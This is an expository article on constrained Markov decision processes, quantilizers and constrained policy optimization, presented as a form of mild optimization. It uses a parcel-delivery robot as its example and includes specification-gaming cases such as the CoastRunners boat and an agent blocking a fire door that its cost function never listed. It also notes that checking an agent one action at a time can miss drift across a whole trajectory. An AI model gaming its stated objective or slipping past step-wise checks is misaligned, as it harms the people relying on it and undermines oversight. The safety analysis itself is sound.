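# Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Episode-Wide Cost Budgets as a Model of Mild Optimization

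## Cost budgets, base policies and mild optimization

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions to earn rewards while keeping its total cost under a limit. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Engineers use it when a single score can't capture everything that matters. For example, a warehouse robot should be fast, but it should also seldom bump into people. A cost limit might also help when an agent's goal is slightly wrong. Pursuing such a goal as hard as possible may do a lot of harm, and a budget that covers a whole run of the agent's behaviour might restrain that pursuit.

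### The model and its budget

A Markov decision process (MDP) can describe a robot courier that brings ten parcels to a block of flats every morning. The state is everything that affects what happens next, which here means where the robot is, which parcels it still carries and where it has left the others. An action is a choice available in that state, here which of ten spots to leave the next parcel in. The fastest spot saves nine seconds compared with the slowest, the next fastest saves eight, and so on down to zero. The robot's reward for each parcel is the number of seconds saved. After each action, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, which is the Markov property.

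A policy specifies how likely the robot is to take each action in each state. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run from the first state to the last, and T is its number of steps. In the robot example, an episode is one morning's round and T is ten. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2017) note in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-Based Markov Decision Processes* that policies are usually judged by their expected cumulative reward, which is the total reward over an episode, averaged over the possible random outcomes.

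A CMDP adds a second tally. Suppose that residents complain because the robot holds up the lift, and the owner writes down a cost of one unit for every minute of blocked lift. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at each step, c₁, c₂ and so on for the costs, and d for the budget. The robot's problem is then to

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expected value under the robot's policy. With d = 5, the robot may block the lift for five minutes per round on average, and it may spend those minutes wherever they buy the most: four at one door, say, and none at the next five. A cap of half a minute on each parcel would rule that out, even on a round that bothered nobody. This freedom to shift cost between steps is what an episode-wide budget offers over a step-by-step limit.

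The standard CMDP limits only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still occasionally cause a long delay. For example, a policy that causes no delay in nineteen rounds and blocks the lift for 100 minutes in the twentieth satisfies a five-minute limit, because its average delay is five minutes. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead constrains a quantile of the cumulative cost, which limits the probability that a round goes over a set level, and uses the ordinary expected-cost constraint as the point of comparison.

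The occupancy measure of a policy lists, for every pair of a state and an action, the expected number of times per episode that the policy takes that action in that state. The expected cost is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the cost of its pair. If the robot holds the lift at two deliveries per round on average, for three minutes each time, the expected cost is six minutes and the policy is one minute over budget. Expected reward is calculated in the same way, which is why exact solution methods for CMDPs work with occupancy measures.

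The agent still maximizes reward, choosing the highest-scoring policy among all those that fit the budget. The budget restrains the robot only along the one dimension that the owner thought to include in the cost function.

### Why stop short of the maximum

Designers rarely manage to specify everything they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases in which a system scored well on its stated objective and badly on the one its designers intended. A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for walking speed grew very large legs and then fell over. In both cases the objective was a sensible description of ordinary play or walking, but it failed on behaviour so odd that nobody had imagined it when choosing the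 objective.

The parcel round has a similar problem. Suppose the fastest of the ten spots is beside the fire door. Human couriers occasionally leave one parcel there, which is harmless, but ten parcels would block the door. Seconds saved is a fair guide as long as the robot behaves roughly as couriers do, but the highest-scoring round puts every parcel against the fire door. The CMDP does not prevent this. The robot never goes near the lift on such a round, so the stated cost, which is the cost the owner wrote down, is zero, and the round uses none of the budget. The true cost, which measures the harm the owner cares about, is large, and all of it is hidden cost, the part that the stated cost misses.

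Mild optimization means pursuing an objective only to a limited degree, so that errors in the objective do limited harm. Whether it helps depends on how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal, meaning how common very large gaps are. When the tail is long, pushing the measure up can bring the goal down. In the fire door example, the robot could maximize with little harm if the worst outcome were a few annoyed residents, but the long tail includes a blocked exit during a fire.

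The simplest mild agent would be a satisficer, which accepts any option whose reward exceeds some threshold. The well-known problem is that many terrible options exceed it too, and a satisficer could meet the threshold by building a second agent that maximizes reward. The threshold does not rank the options above it, so a fix needs some outside standard of normal behaviour.

### Quantilizers

That standard is the base policy, a trusted way of behaving to compare with the agent's own. Human demonstrations are the usual candidate. They are used because, in Carey's framework, a teacher may leave something out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations make up for it. The robot's owner never mentioned fire doors, but the couriers the robot watched did not block them.

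Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this into a decision rule. A q-quantilizer ranks the options by the stated objective, keeps the top-ranked ones that together have probability q under the base policy, and draws one at random in proportion to its base-policy probability. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best tenth of what a human courier might do. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the base policy might take. Carey states that if the base policy takes an action with probability D, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D/q, and the guarantee follows from this bound.

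For a single decision, the expected cost under a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base policy. This holds for every non-negative cost function, so nobody needs to know which one is the true one. The theory of base policies covers the proof and the sense in which no other rule does better. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the limit as 10 times the base cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If human couriers crush somebody's flowerpot with one parcel in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer does so with at most one in 1,000, even though its instructions don't mention flowerpots.

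The base policy also addresses the problem with satisficers, which may hand their job to a maximizer. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will seldom do this if the move is very unlikely under the base policy.

However, the guarantee only limits expected harm to 1/q times that of the base policy, so it allows a lot of harm if the base policy is already harmful. MIRI mentions that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, a base policy's actions might often do serious harm and just as often do a great deal of good, so that it comes out fine on average. The bound would let the harm grow without ensuring that the good survives the selection. *Quantilization*, an entry in the online forum LessWrong's topic guide, also describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

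### What happens over many steps

The second weakness in MIRI's summary is poor behaviour in repeated games, which matters more than the first for an agent that acts over whole episodes. Suppose the robot applies the 0.1-quantilizer separately to each parcel. How much more likely can a given round become than it was under the human couriers?

The probability of a trajectory is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the world responds as it did. The world's response probabilities are the same whoever is acting, so dividing the robot's trajectory probability by the couriers' cancels them. This leaves the trajectory's density ratio, which is the product over all T steps of the robot's probability for the action divided by the couriers' probability for it. Each factor is at most 1/q, so the density ratio is at most (1/q)^T, which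 is 10¹⁰ for q = 0.1 and T = 10.

In the fire door example, the robot reaches this upper bound exactly. If human couriers use the ten spots equally often, they leave all ten parcels at the fire door with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion rounds. The fire door is the fastest spot, so it alone makes up the top tenth of the couriers' choices for each parcel. The 0.1-quantilizer therefore leaves every parcel there and blocks the door on every round, even though each single choice is one that couriers make for one parcel in ten.

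Making each step milder can fix this. To hold the ratio for a whole T-step episode to 10, the per-step q has to be 10 to the power −1/T, which is about 0.79 for ten steps and about 0.98 for a hundred. At 0.98, the robot discards only the worst 2% of what the couriers would do at each step, so it hardly optimizes at all.

The other fix is to quantilize once, over complete courses of action. Carey does this for multi-step tasks by treating entire policies as the "actions" in the definition and the return over a whole episode as the reward. The single-decision bound then covers the episode, since there is only one decision. The options compare as follows, using the numbers from the parcel example and a normal approximation for the last row:

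| How the robot chooses | Largest ratio, 10 parcels | Seconds saved, 10 parcels | Largest ratio, 100 parcels | Seconds saved, 100 parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the couriers do | 1 | 45 | 1 | 450 |
| q = 0.1 at every parcel | 10¹⁰ | 90 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 900 |
| q = 0.79 or 0.98 at every parcel | 10 | about 55 | 10 | about 460 |
| q = 0.1 once, over whole rounds | 10 | about 61 | 10 | about 500 |

Selecting among whole rounds achieves more with the same ratio than dividing that ratio among the steps. It still loses most of the gain from step-by-step selection without rationing, and the loss grows with the length of the round, because the best tenth of long rounds is not much better than the average long round. The agent must also compare complete plans before it starts, which is easy for parcels in a hallway but much harder when the environment responds to its actions.

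Step-by-step quantilization is still fine if the steps are independent games, so that nothing done in one affects the next, and the costs simply add up. Suppose each parcel at the fire door takes the caretaker one minute to move, however many others lie there. In a round of ten parcels, the couriers leave one there, which takes one minute to move, and the 0.1-quantilizer leaves all ten, which takes ten minutes. The total rises by a factor of 10, or 1/q, and it would rise by the same factor over a hundred parcels. The single-decision bound limits the increase at each step to a factor of ten, so the sum also grows at most tenfold.

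Both conditions, additive costs and independent steps, are needed. One can also write the blocked door as an additive cost that is zero for the first nine parcels and large at the tenth if the other nine are already there. The steps are then no longer independent, because earlier choices determine the robot's state when it reaches the tenth parcel, and the factor of 10¹⁰ returns. Most tasks worth giving to an agent have steps that build on one another, so the exception has limited use.

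A similar gap between steps and episodes appears in language models. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares an agent after reinforcement learning with its base model. It scores single actions separately from complete trajectories, and scores the trajectories by the logarithm of the same density ratio. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the trained agent's individual actions remained plausible under the base model. The agent was not a quantilizer, but checking one action at a time would have revealed little unusual, regardless of the density ratio over the whole trajectory.

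A cost budget limits the total cost of an episode to d, whether the episode has ten steps or a hundred. But somebody has to write the cost function, and if the owner considers only the lift, the budget does not protect the fire door. A quantilizer needs no cost function and protects against harms that nobody listed, but its protection weakens when the agent applies it step by step. Can a budget over the whole episode keep optimization mild even when the cost function is unknown or wrong, or does it also need a trusted base policy?

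## What can be proved when the cost function is correct

The easiest case to analyse is when the stated cost is the true cost and the robot knows how its actions change the world. Mathematicians worked out most of the theory for this case in the 1990s. It describes the form of the best policy under a budget, how that policy uses the budget, and what it guarantees the owner.

### A linear program

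The robot's expected reward depends on its policy in a complicated way, because where it is at the fifth parcel depends on its choices at the first four. For episodes of fixed length, the standard solution is to choose the occupancy measure first and then derive the policy from it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) describes this method, following a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

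Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in state s at step t and takes action a there. Adding these numbers up over the steps gives the expected visits that make up the occupancy measure. The CMDP then becomes:

maximize Σ xₜ(s, a) · rₜ(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions, subject to

- Σₐ x₁(s, a) = the probability of starting in s, for every state s
- Σₐ xₜ(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) · xₜ₋₁(s′, a′), summed over all s′ and a′, for every state s and every later step t
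- Σ xₜ(s, a) · cₜ(s, a) ≤ d
- xₜ(s, a) ≥ 0

Here P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The first two rows are the flow constraints, which make the probability of being in a state equal to the probability of having arrived there. The third row is the budget. Every row is linear in x, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Under the resulting policy, the robot in state s at step t takes action a with probability xₜ(s, a) divided by the sum of xₜ(s, b) over all actions b.

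The same division shows that the robot can keep its expected cost within budget without tracking how long it has blocked the lift this morning. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post with short proofs of the main results, starts from any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, and builds a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected reward and cost. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, a forerunner of Altman's book, establishes that memoryless policies are optimal even with infinitely many states, as long as the states can be listed.

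### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose the robot makes one choice per round. It can hold the lift throughout, which saves 120 seconds and blocks the lift for eight minutes, or call the lift for each trip, which saves no time and blocks nobody. The budget is five minutes. If the robot holds the lift with probability p, it saves 120p seconds and blocks the lift for 8p minutes on average. The largest p that keeps average blocking within the budget is 5/8, which saves an average of 75 seconds.

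Without a budget, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because the possible occupancy measures form a convex shape whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner. The budget constraint cuts this shape and creates new corners. Each new corner lies on an edge between a deterministic policy that is within budget and one that exceeds it, so it is a mixture of the two. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a second linear program that computes optimal policies in this mixed form.

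In the lift example, forbidding the coin toss reduces the saving from 75 seconds to zero. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that the loss from forbidding it can be as large as the gap between the best policy and the worst.

### The price of cost

One can also solve the example by charging the robot for cost. Let λ, the Lagrange multiplier, be a price in seconds per minute of blocked lift, charged on whatever exceeds the budget and refunded on whatever falls short. The robot's score is

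120p − λ(8p − 5) = (120 − 8λ)p + 5λ.

The robot's best score is 120 − 3λ when λ is below 15, from always holding the lift, and 5λ when λ is above 15, from never holding it. This best score is lowest at λ = 15, where it is 75, the same as the saving of the best policy within the budget. The multiplier also gives the extra seconds saved per extra minute of budget. With six minutes instead of five, p rises to 6/8 and the robot saves 90 seconds instead of 75. With eight minutes or more, the robot holds the lift every morning, so extra budget saves no more time and the multiplier is zero.

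This agreement between the two calculations is strong duality. Write R(π) and C(π) for the expected reward and cost of a policy π, and d for the budget. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum over all policies of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) is at least the constrained optimum, because the subtracted term is never positive for a policy within the budget. Strong duality means that the lowest of these upper bounds equals the constrained optimum. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves the result again for episodes of fixed length under Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to have an expected cost strictly below the budget.

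A finite CMDP doesn't strictly need that condition. As *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) points out, duality for linear programs holds without it. What Slater's condition adds is a ceiling on the price. Take any policy that is strictly under budget and call the unspent part its slack. At the optimal price this policy scores its own reward plus λ times its slack, and no policy can score more than the constrained optimum. Therefore

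λ ≤ (optimal reward − reward of the policy with slack) / slack.

In the lift example, never holding the lift earns nothing and leaves five minutes of slack, so λ is at most 75/5 = 15, which is its true value. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) states the bound as one over the slack, which is equivalent when rewards differ by at most one. With a budget of zero there is no slack, and every λ from 15 upwards solves the example equally well. This matters for learning algorithms that have to search for λ.

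The owner cannot enforce the budget by computing the multiplier λ, subtracting 15 seconds for every blocked minute and giving the robot an ordinary MDP. At λ = 15 every value of p scores 75, so a robot that maximizes the adjusted reward could hold the lift every morning and go three minutes over budget without lowering its score. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) includes constrained MDPs in a wider class of problems whose goals no fixed reward function on states and actions can express.

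The best policy also uses the whole budget, unless it already earns the highest average reward possible without a budget. Suppose a policy is under budget and some other policy, even one that exceeds the budget, earns more on average. The robot could follow the other policy on a small share of mornings. This would raise its average reward and, if the share is small enough, keep its average cost within the budget, so the original policy was not optimal.

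### What an average allows

In the lift example, the best policy under an average limit of five minutes blocks the lift for eight minutes on five mornings out of eight, so most rounds exceed the owner's five-minute figure.

A budget of d on expected cost also gives a weak limit on single episodes. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that an episode costs k or more by d/k. With a budget of 1, the probability that an episode costs 100 or more is at most 1%. A policy that costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest reaches this bound, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

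The average also runs over starting points. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, and a safety tally that must not be negative on average. An agent that starts on the right gets a reward of one and adds one to the tally. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, which changes neither, or move right, which gets a reward of one and subtracts one from the tally. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must never move. If a quarter of them start on the right, the gains to the tally from those episodes offset the losses from moving in a third of the others. What the agent may do on the left therefore depends on how often it starts on the right. Similarly, if a robot serves two buildings under one budget, quiet mornings in the first can offset a blocked lift in the second.

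*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that when constraints need to hold only in expectation, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. This problem does not arise when the constraints must hold on every individual run.

### Stricter limits and their computational cost

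A chance constraint, Pr[C > d] ≤ ε, restricts how often an episode's total cost C may exceed the limit d. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2025) shows that this is equivalent to a quantile constraint, which requires the (1 − ε) quantile of C to be at most d. An almost-sure constraint sets ε to zero. An every-step constraint, called an anytime constraint in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024), also requires the running total to stay within the limit at every step. The difference matters when costs can be negative. If fuel use is a cost and refuelling a negative cost, a car could run out of fuel during its trip and still finish within the limit.

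The lift example comes out very differently under each of them:

| Limit of five minutes on | How often the robot holds the lift | Average seconds saved | Exact solution in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 62.5% of rounds | 75 | Polynomial time |
| Cost in 90% of rounds (chance or quantile) | 10% of rounds | 12 | NP-hard |
| Cost at every step | Never | 0 | NP-hard |

A problem is NP-hard if an algorithm that solves every case of it in polynomial time could also be used to solve a large family of difficult problems in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

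A chance constraint isn't always safer than a constraint on expected cost. It limits how often a round goes over budget but not by how much, so a robot that may exceed five minutes in one round out of ten could block the lift for an hour in that round. An expected budget of five minutes would rule that out, since the hour alone adds six minutes to the average.

To satisfy an every-step limit, the robot does need to remember how much of its budget it has used. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without this memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps. They add the cumulative cost to the state, which is equivalent to adding the remaining budget. The robot starts the morning with a budget of five minutes, each action reduces the remainder by its cost, and the robot may choose only actions that are certain not to take the remainder below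 zero. The result is an ordinary MDP with no separate constraint, in which some deterministic policy is always optimal.

However, the enlarged problem can be huge. If costs are whole minutes, a five-minute budget has six possible remainders, so the number of states grows at most sixfold. If costs have many decimal places, ten deliveries with two options each can leave 2¹⁰ different remainders, and a hundred deliveries can leave 2¹⁰⁰. McMahan and Zhu show that this difficulty is fundamental, because the constrained problem includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Each step offers one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard.

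The problem is much easier if the agent may exceed the limit by a small margin. If single costs are also not too large, McMahan and Zhu's approximation runs in polynomial time and finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best policy that complies exactly. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gave the first such algorithm for chance constraints. This algorithm also adds a budget to the state, but the agent chooses, as part of each action, how much budget to pass on to each possible next state.

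Random policies also have drawbacks. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial-Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Requiring a deterministic policy makes even the expected-cost problem NP-hard. The paper does give a polynomial-time method for finding a deterministic policy that meets a single cost limit, whether the limit applies in expectation, almost surely or at every step, with a reward as close as desired to the best possible. An owner who wants exact solutions to large problems therefore has to accept a cost limit that holds only on average and a policy that acts at random.

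### A maximizer in every other direction

When the stated cost is the true cost, the budget caps expected harm at d however hard the robot optimizes, so the robot does not have to be mild for the bound to hold. This is a cost-specific guarantee, meaning a bound on one named cost function.

The agent is mild only in that it limits cost. By strong duality, its policy is one of those that maximize reward minus λ times cost, so it is an ordinary maximizer with a penalty on one quantity. Suppose the owner learns about the fire door, sets the cost of a blocked exit at 1,000 units and gives it a separate budget of five. Nine parcels still leave the exit usable. The best round that never blocks it puts nine parcels at the fire door and the tenth at the next fastest spot, which saves 89 seconds instead of 90. But this leaves the budget unused, so the optimal policy also blocks the exit completely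 in one round out of 200, to save one more second each time. A human courier would not block a fire exit to save a second. The owner can prevent this by setting the budget to zero, and the robot will then leave nine parcels at the fire door every morning.

A tighter budget doesn't make the robot milder about anything that has zero cost. If only the lift has a cost, the robot still blocks the fire door. The stricter constraints don't change this, because they limit the same quantity, only more reliably.

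A budget can restrain an agent more broadly if the cost is a resource that most ambitious plans need, such as electricity or running time. A robot with one hour of battery life can't do much damage that requires two hours of operation. But the budget only helps against harms that use a lot of the resource. For example, blocking a fire door takes no more electricity than delivering the parcels properly.

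## What can be proved about Lagrangian training and Constrained Policy Optimization

The linear program needs a list of every state and the probability of every transition. Neither is available for a robot that steers by camera, and its policy is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The robot has to learn from practice rounds by trying a policy, recording the reward and the stated cost, and adjusting the parameters. The Lagrangian method moves the policy's cost towards the budget by adjusting, during training, how much each unit of cost counts against the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead predicts the updated policy's cost before making each update.

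### Learning the price of cost

The Lagrangian method, also called the primal-dual method, repeats two updates:

1. Change the policy to raise R(π) − λC(π), the expected reward minus λ times the expected cost.
2. Measure the cost of the new policy and replace λ by λ + α(C(π) − d), or by zero if that is negative. The step size α sets how strongly λ reacts.

The Lagrange multiplier therefore rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under. We can expect this to work because, by strong duality, the best score at the right multiplier equals the constrained optimum.

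In the lift example, holding the lift saves 120 seconds and blocks it for eight minutes. The budget is five minutes, and the right value of λ is 15 seconds per minute. Suppose that the first update always finds the best policy for the current λ, and that α is 2.

| Update | λ | Robot holds the lift | Minutes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | Always | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | Always | 3 |
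| 4 | 18 | Never | −5 |
| 5 | 8 | Always | 3 |
| 6 | 14 | Always | 3 |
| 7 | 20 | Never | −5 |
| 8 | 10 | Always | 3 |
| 9 | 16 | Never | −5 |
| 10 | 6 | Always | 3 |

The tenth row repeats the second, so the cycle repeats forever. The robot never adopts the best policy, which holds the lift in five rounds out of eight. A smaller α keeps λ closer to 15, but the policy still jumps between always holding the lift and never holding it, because one of these is the best response to any λ other than exactly 15.

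Changing the policy gradually doesn't prevent this. While λ is above 15, the robot holds the lift less and less often. λ is still above 15 when the frequency reaches the right level, so the frequency keeps falling. It rises again only after several rounds under budget have brought λ below 15, and then it overshoots in the other direction. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) plots these oscillations for a standard primal-dual method on a problem of the same kind, a single choice between two actions under one constraint.

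The delay matters more when the agent suddenly gets better at its task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with the Lagrangian method. The robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run at around the 350th iteration, when the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. For a simpler agent, they tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the agent within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

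### Averages and cancelled errors

The average over all these policies behaves much better than any one of them. Each multiplier update adds α times the violation to λ, and the rule that λ can't go below zero only ever makes it larger. If λ starts at zero, then after K updates

average violation ≤ (current λ) / (αK).

As long as λ stays below a fixed limit, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. In the lift example λ never exceeds 20, so after 100 updates the average violation is at most 0.1 minutes, even though the robot was three minutes over budget in most of those updates.

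This is why many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods concern a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random. Lu and colleagues object that the user has to store all of these policies, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random pick. A lift robot that picks a policy at random each morning behaves like the best policy, but if the manufacturer picks once and installs the result, there is a 5/8 chance that the robot will block the lift for eight minutes every morning.

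Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two ways to add up the violations over K episodes of learning:

- Weak regret is the sum of C(πₖ) − d, so an episode under budget cancels one over budget.
- Strong regret is the sum of the positive parts only, so nothing cancels.

Weak and strong regret are also defined for lost reward. In the lift example, the weak regret for violations returns to the same value after every cycle of eight updates, while the strong regret grows by 15 minutes per cycle, reaching about 1,500 minutes after 800 updates. Even strong regret measures only expected cost, so it does not count single rounds that go over budget.

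In the experiments of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, the plain primal-dual algorithm's strong regret could grow in proportion to the number of episodes, as in the lift example. The cancellation arises only if the reward conflicts with the constraint, because otherwise the agent can easily satisfy the constraint.

Efroni and colleagues had already shown that learning algorithms based on linear programs avoid the cancellation, at a higher computational cost on large problems. They left open whether a Lagrangian algorithm could do the same. Müller and colleagues gave a partial answer by replacing the penalty λC(π) with a curved one,

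([λ + η(C(π) − d)]₊)² / 2η,

where η is a step size and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. This penalty gets steeper as the robot goes further over budget, so its best response can lie between always and never. With η = 10 and λ = 0, the lift robot does best by holding the lift in 13 rounds out of 16, which puts it 1.5 minutes over budget. The multiplier then becomes 0 + 10 × 1.5 = 15. At that price the best response is five rounds out of eight, and the robot stays there.

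This example takes the costs and transitions as known, but Müller and colleagues prove their result for an agent that has to learn them. With high probability, its strong regret grows only as the square root of K, for both reward and violations. If the regret for violations were exactly √K minutes, at most 100 of the first 10,000 episodes could have a policy a full minute over budget.

The real bound is larger. For a problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, one of its terms is 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the cost is at most one per step, no episode can exceed the budget by more than 10, so the bound rules nothing out until after about ten million episodes.

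The algorithm also needs a policy that the user already knows to be strictly within budget, and a lower bound on its slack. Müller and colleagues give the example of a racing car that must stay on the track, where the known policy could be to drive arbitrarily slowly and stay well inside the edges. The agent first repeats this policy to learn about its environment, which takes longer when there is less slack. So a trusted policy is useful even when the cost function is correct. But the policy only has to be safe according to the stated cost, and the agent can stop following it afterwards.

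### Guarantees for the final policy

A last-iterate guarantee concerns the policy at the end of training, which is the one that people usually deploy. The typical way to get one is to add a small bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization. If the lift robot's bonus has a weight of eight seconds, its best response to a price λ is to hold the lift with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ − 15)).

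As λ rises from 14 to 16, p now falls smoothly from 73% to 27% instead of jumping from 100% to zero. With α = 0.5, the multiplier settles near 14.5 and p at 5/8. The step size still matters, because with α = 2 the robot would overshoot even with the bonus.

Lu and colleagues measure speed by the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to get within a small error ε of the best reward and of the budget. Each evaluation calculates how to change the policy to improve its score. They list an earlier method for episodes of fixed length and add new results for discounted problems, in which later rewards and costs count for less.

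| Method | Evaluations needed | Extra work to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier primal-dual method | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per multiplier step | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, starting from a well-trained first policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |
| Lu and colleagues, policy almost fully retrained for each multiplier | 1/ε² | 4 times |

The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The proofs of these rates are simplest when the algorithm can calculate each policy's value exactly, which a robot learning from a limited number of rounds can't do.

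Some older methods appear to converge even faster. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes one that uses optimistic gradients, which correct each step by how much the gradient has just changed, and converges especially fast for problems with a single constraint. But according to Lu and colleagues, the fastest earlier results all rely on a coverage assumption, which requires every state to have some chance of being the first. The courier robot, for example, would need some chance of starting the day on the top floor with half of its parcels already delivered.

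These results do not limit how far a policy exceeds its budget during training. In the smoothed lift example, the robot is still almost three minutes over budget for its first nine updates while λ rises from zero. As *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, primal-dual methods have no bound on the violation during training, and CPO was an attempt to provide one.

### How CPO updates a policy

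CPO is designed to keep every policy within budget, including during training. Ideally, it would choose the best policy that is near the current one and has a cost of at most d. But the robot would have to run a new policy to measure its cost, so CPO forecasts the cost from the rounds already recorded.

The forecast relies on advantages. The cost advantage of an action, A_C(s, a), is how much more cost it leads to than the current policy's average choice in the same state, and the reward advantage A_R(s, a) is the same for reward. CPO discounts both by a factor γ per step, so a cost t steps into the episode counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If πₖ is the current policy and π the new one, the update is:

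maximize E[A_R(s, a)] subject to

- C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence of π from πₖ ≤ δ

The actions in these averages come from the new policy but the states come from the old one, so the objective and the cost forecast are surrogates for the real quantities. If the new policy takes the stairs more often, it will pass doors that the old policy never passed, and the forecast includes no data about them. The second constraint, called the trust region, keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for the forecast to be roughly right. KL divergence is the expected log of the ratio of the new policy's density to the old one's, with actions drawn from the new policy, and CPO averages it over the states that the old policy visits.

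With thousands of parameters, even this problem is too hard to solve directly. CPO therefore treats the reward and cost forecasts as straight lines and the KL divergence as a quadratic curve. Let x be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of the reward and cost forecasts, H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, and c the amount by which the current policy exceeds the budget. The update becomes

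maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

For a single cost limit, Achiam and colleagues give an exact formula for the solution. The formula includes a Lagrange multiplier, but CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update, so it doesn't lag behind the robot's new abilities.

The straight-line approximation may be wrong, so CPO then does a backtracking line search. It checks the proposed step against the forecast cost and the KL limit, both estimated from the recorded rounds, and shortens the step until both constraints hold.

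Sometimes no allowed step is good enough. Within the trust region, the linearized cost can fall by at most √(2δ · bᵀH⁻¹b). If the policy is further over budget than that, CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step,

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b,

which reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows. The line search then checks this step too. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) handles the problem differently. It first improves the reward and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint, so every update has a solution.

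In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. The agent therefore used up some of its budget as it approached danger, before any harm happened.

### How large the violation can be

If CPO solves the surrogate problem exactly, the cost of the next policy satisfies

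C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The proof adds a worst-case forecast error to the surrogate constraint. A small change in the policy changes which states the agent visits, and the effect can build up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The extra cost in each of these states can build up over the same number of steps, which is why (1 − γ) appears squared.

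With a discount factor of 0.99, a step size δ of 0.01 and a cost-advantage term of 0.1, the slack is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

The cost limits in the CPO experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. If the cost is at most one per step, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the theorem allows a higher total than any policy could reach. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used, the slack rises to about 563.

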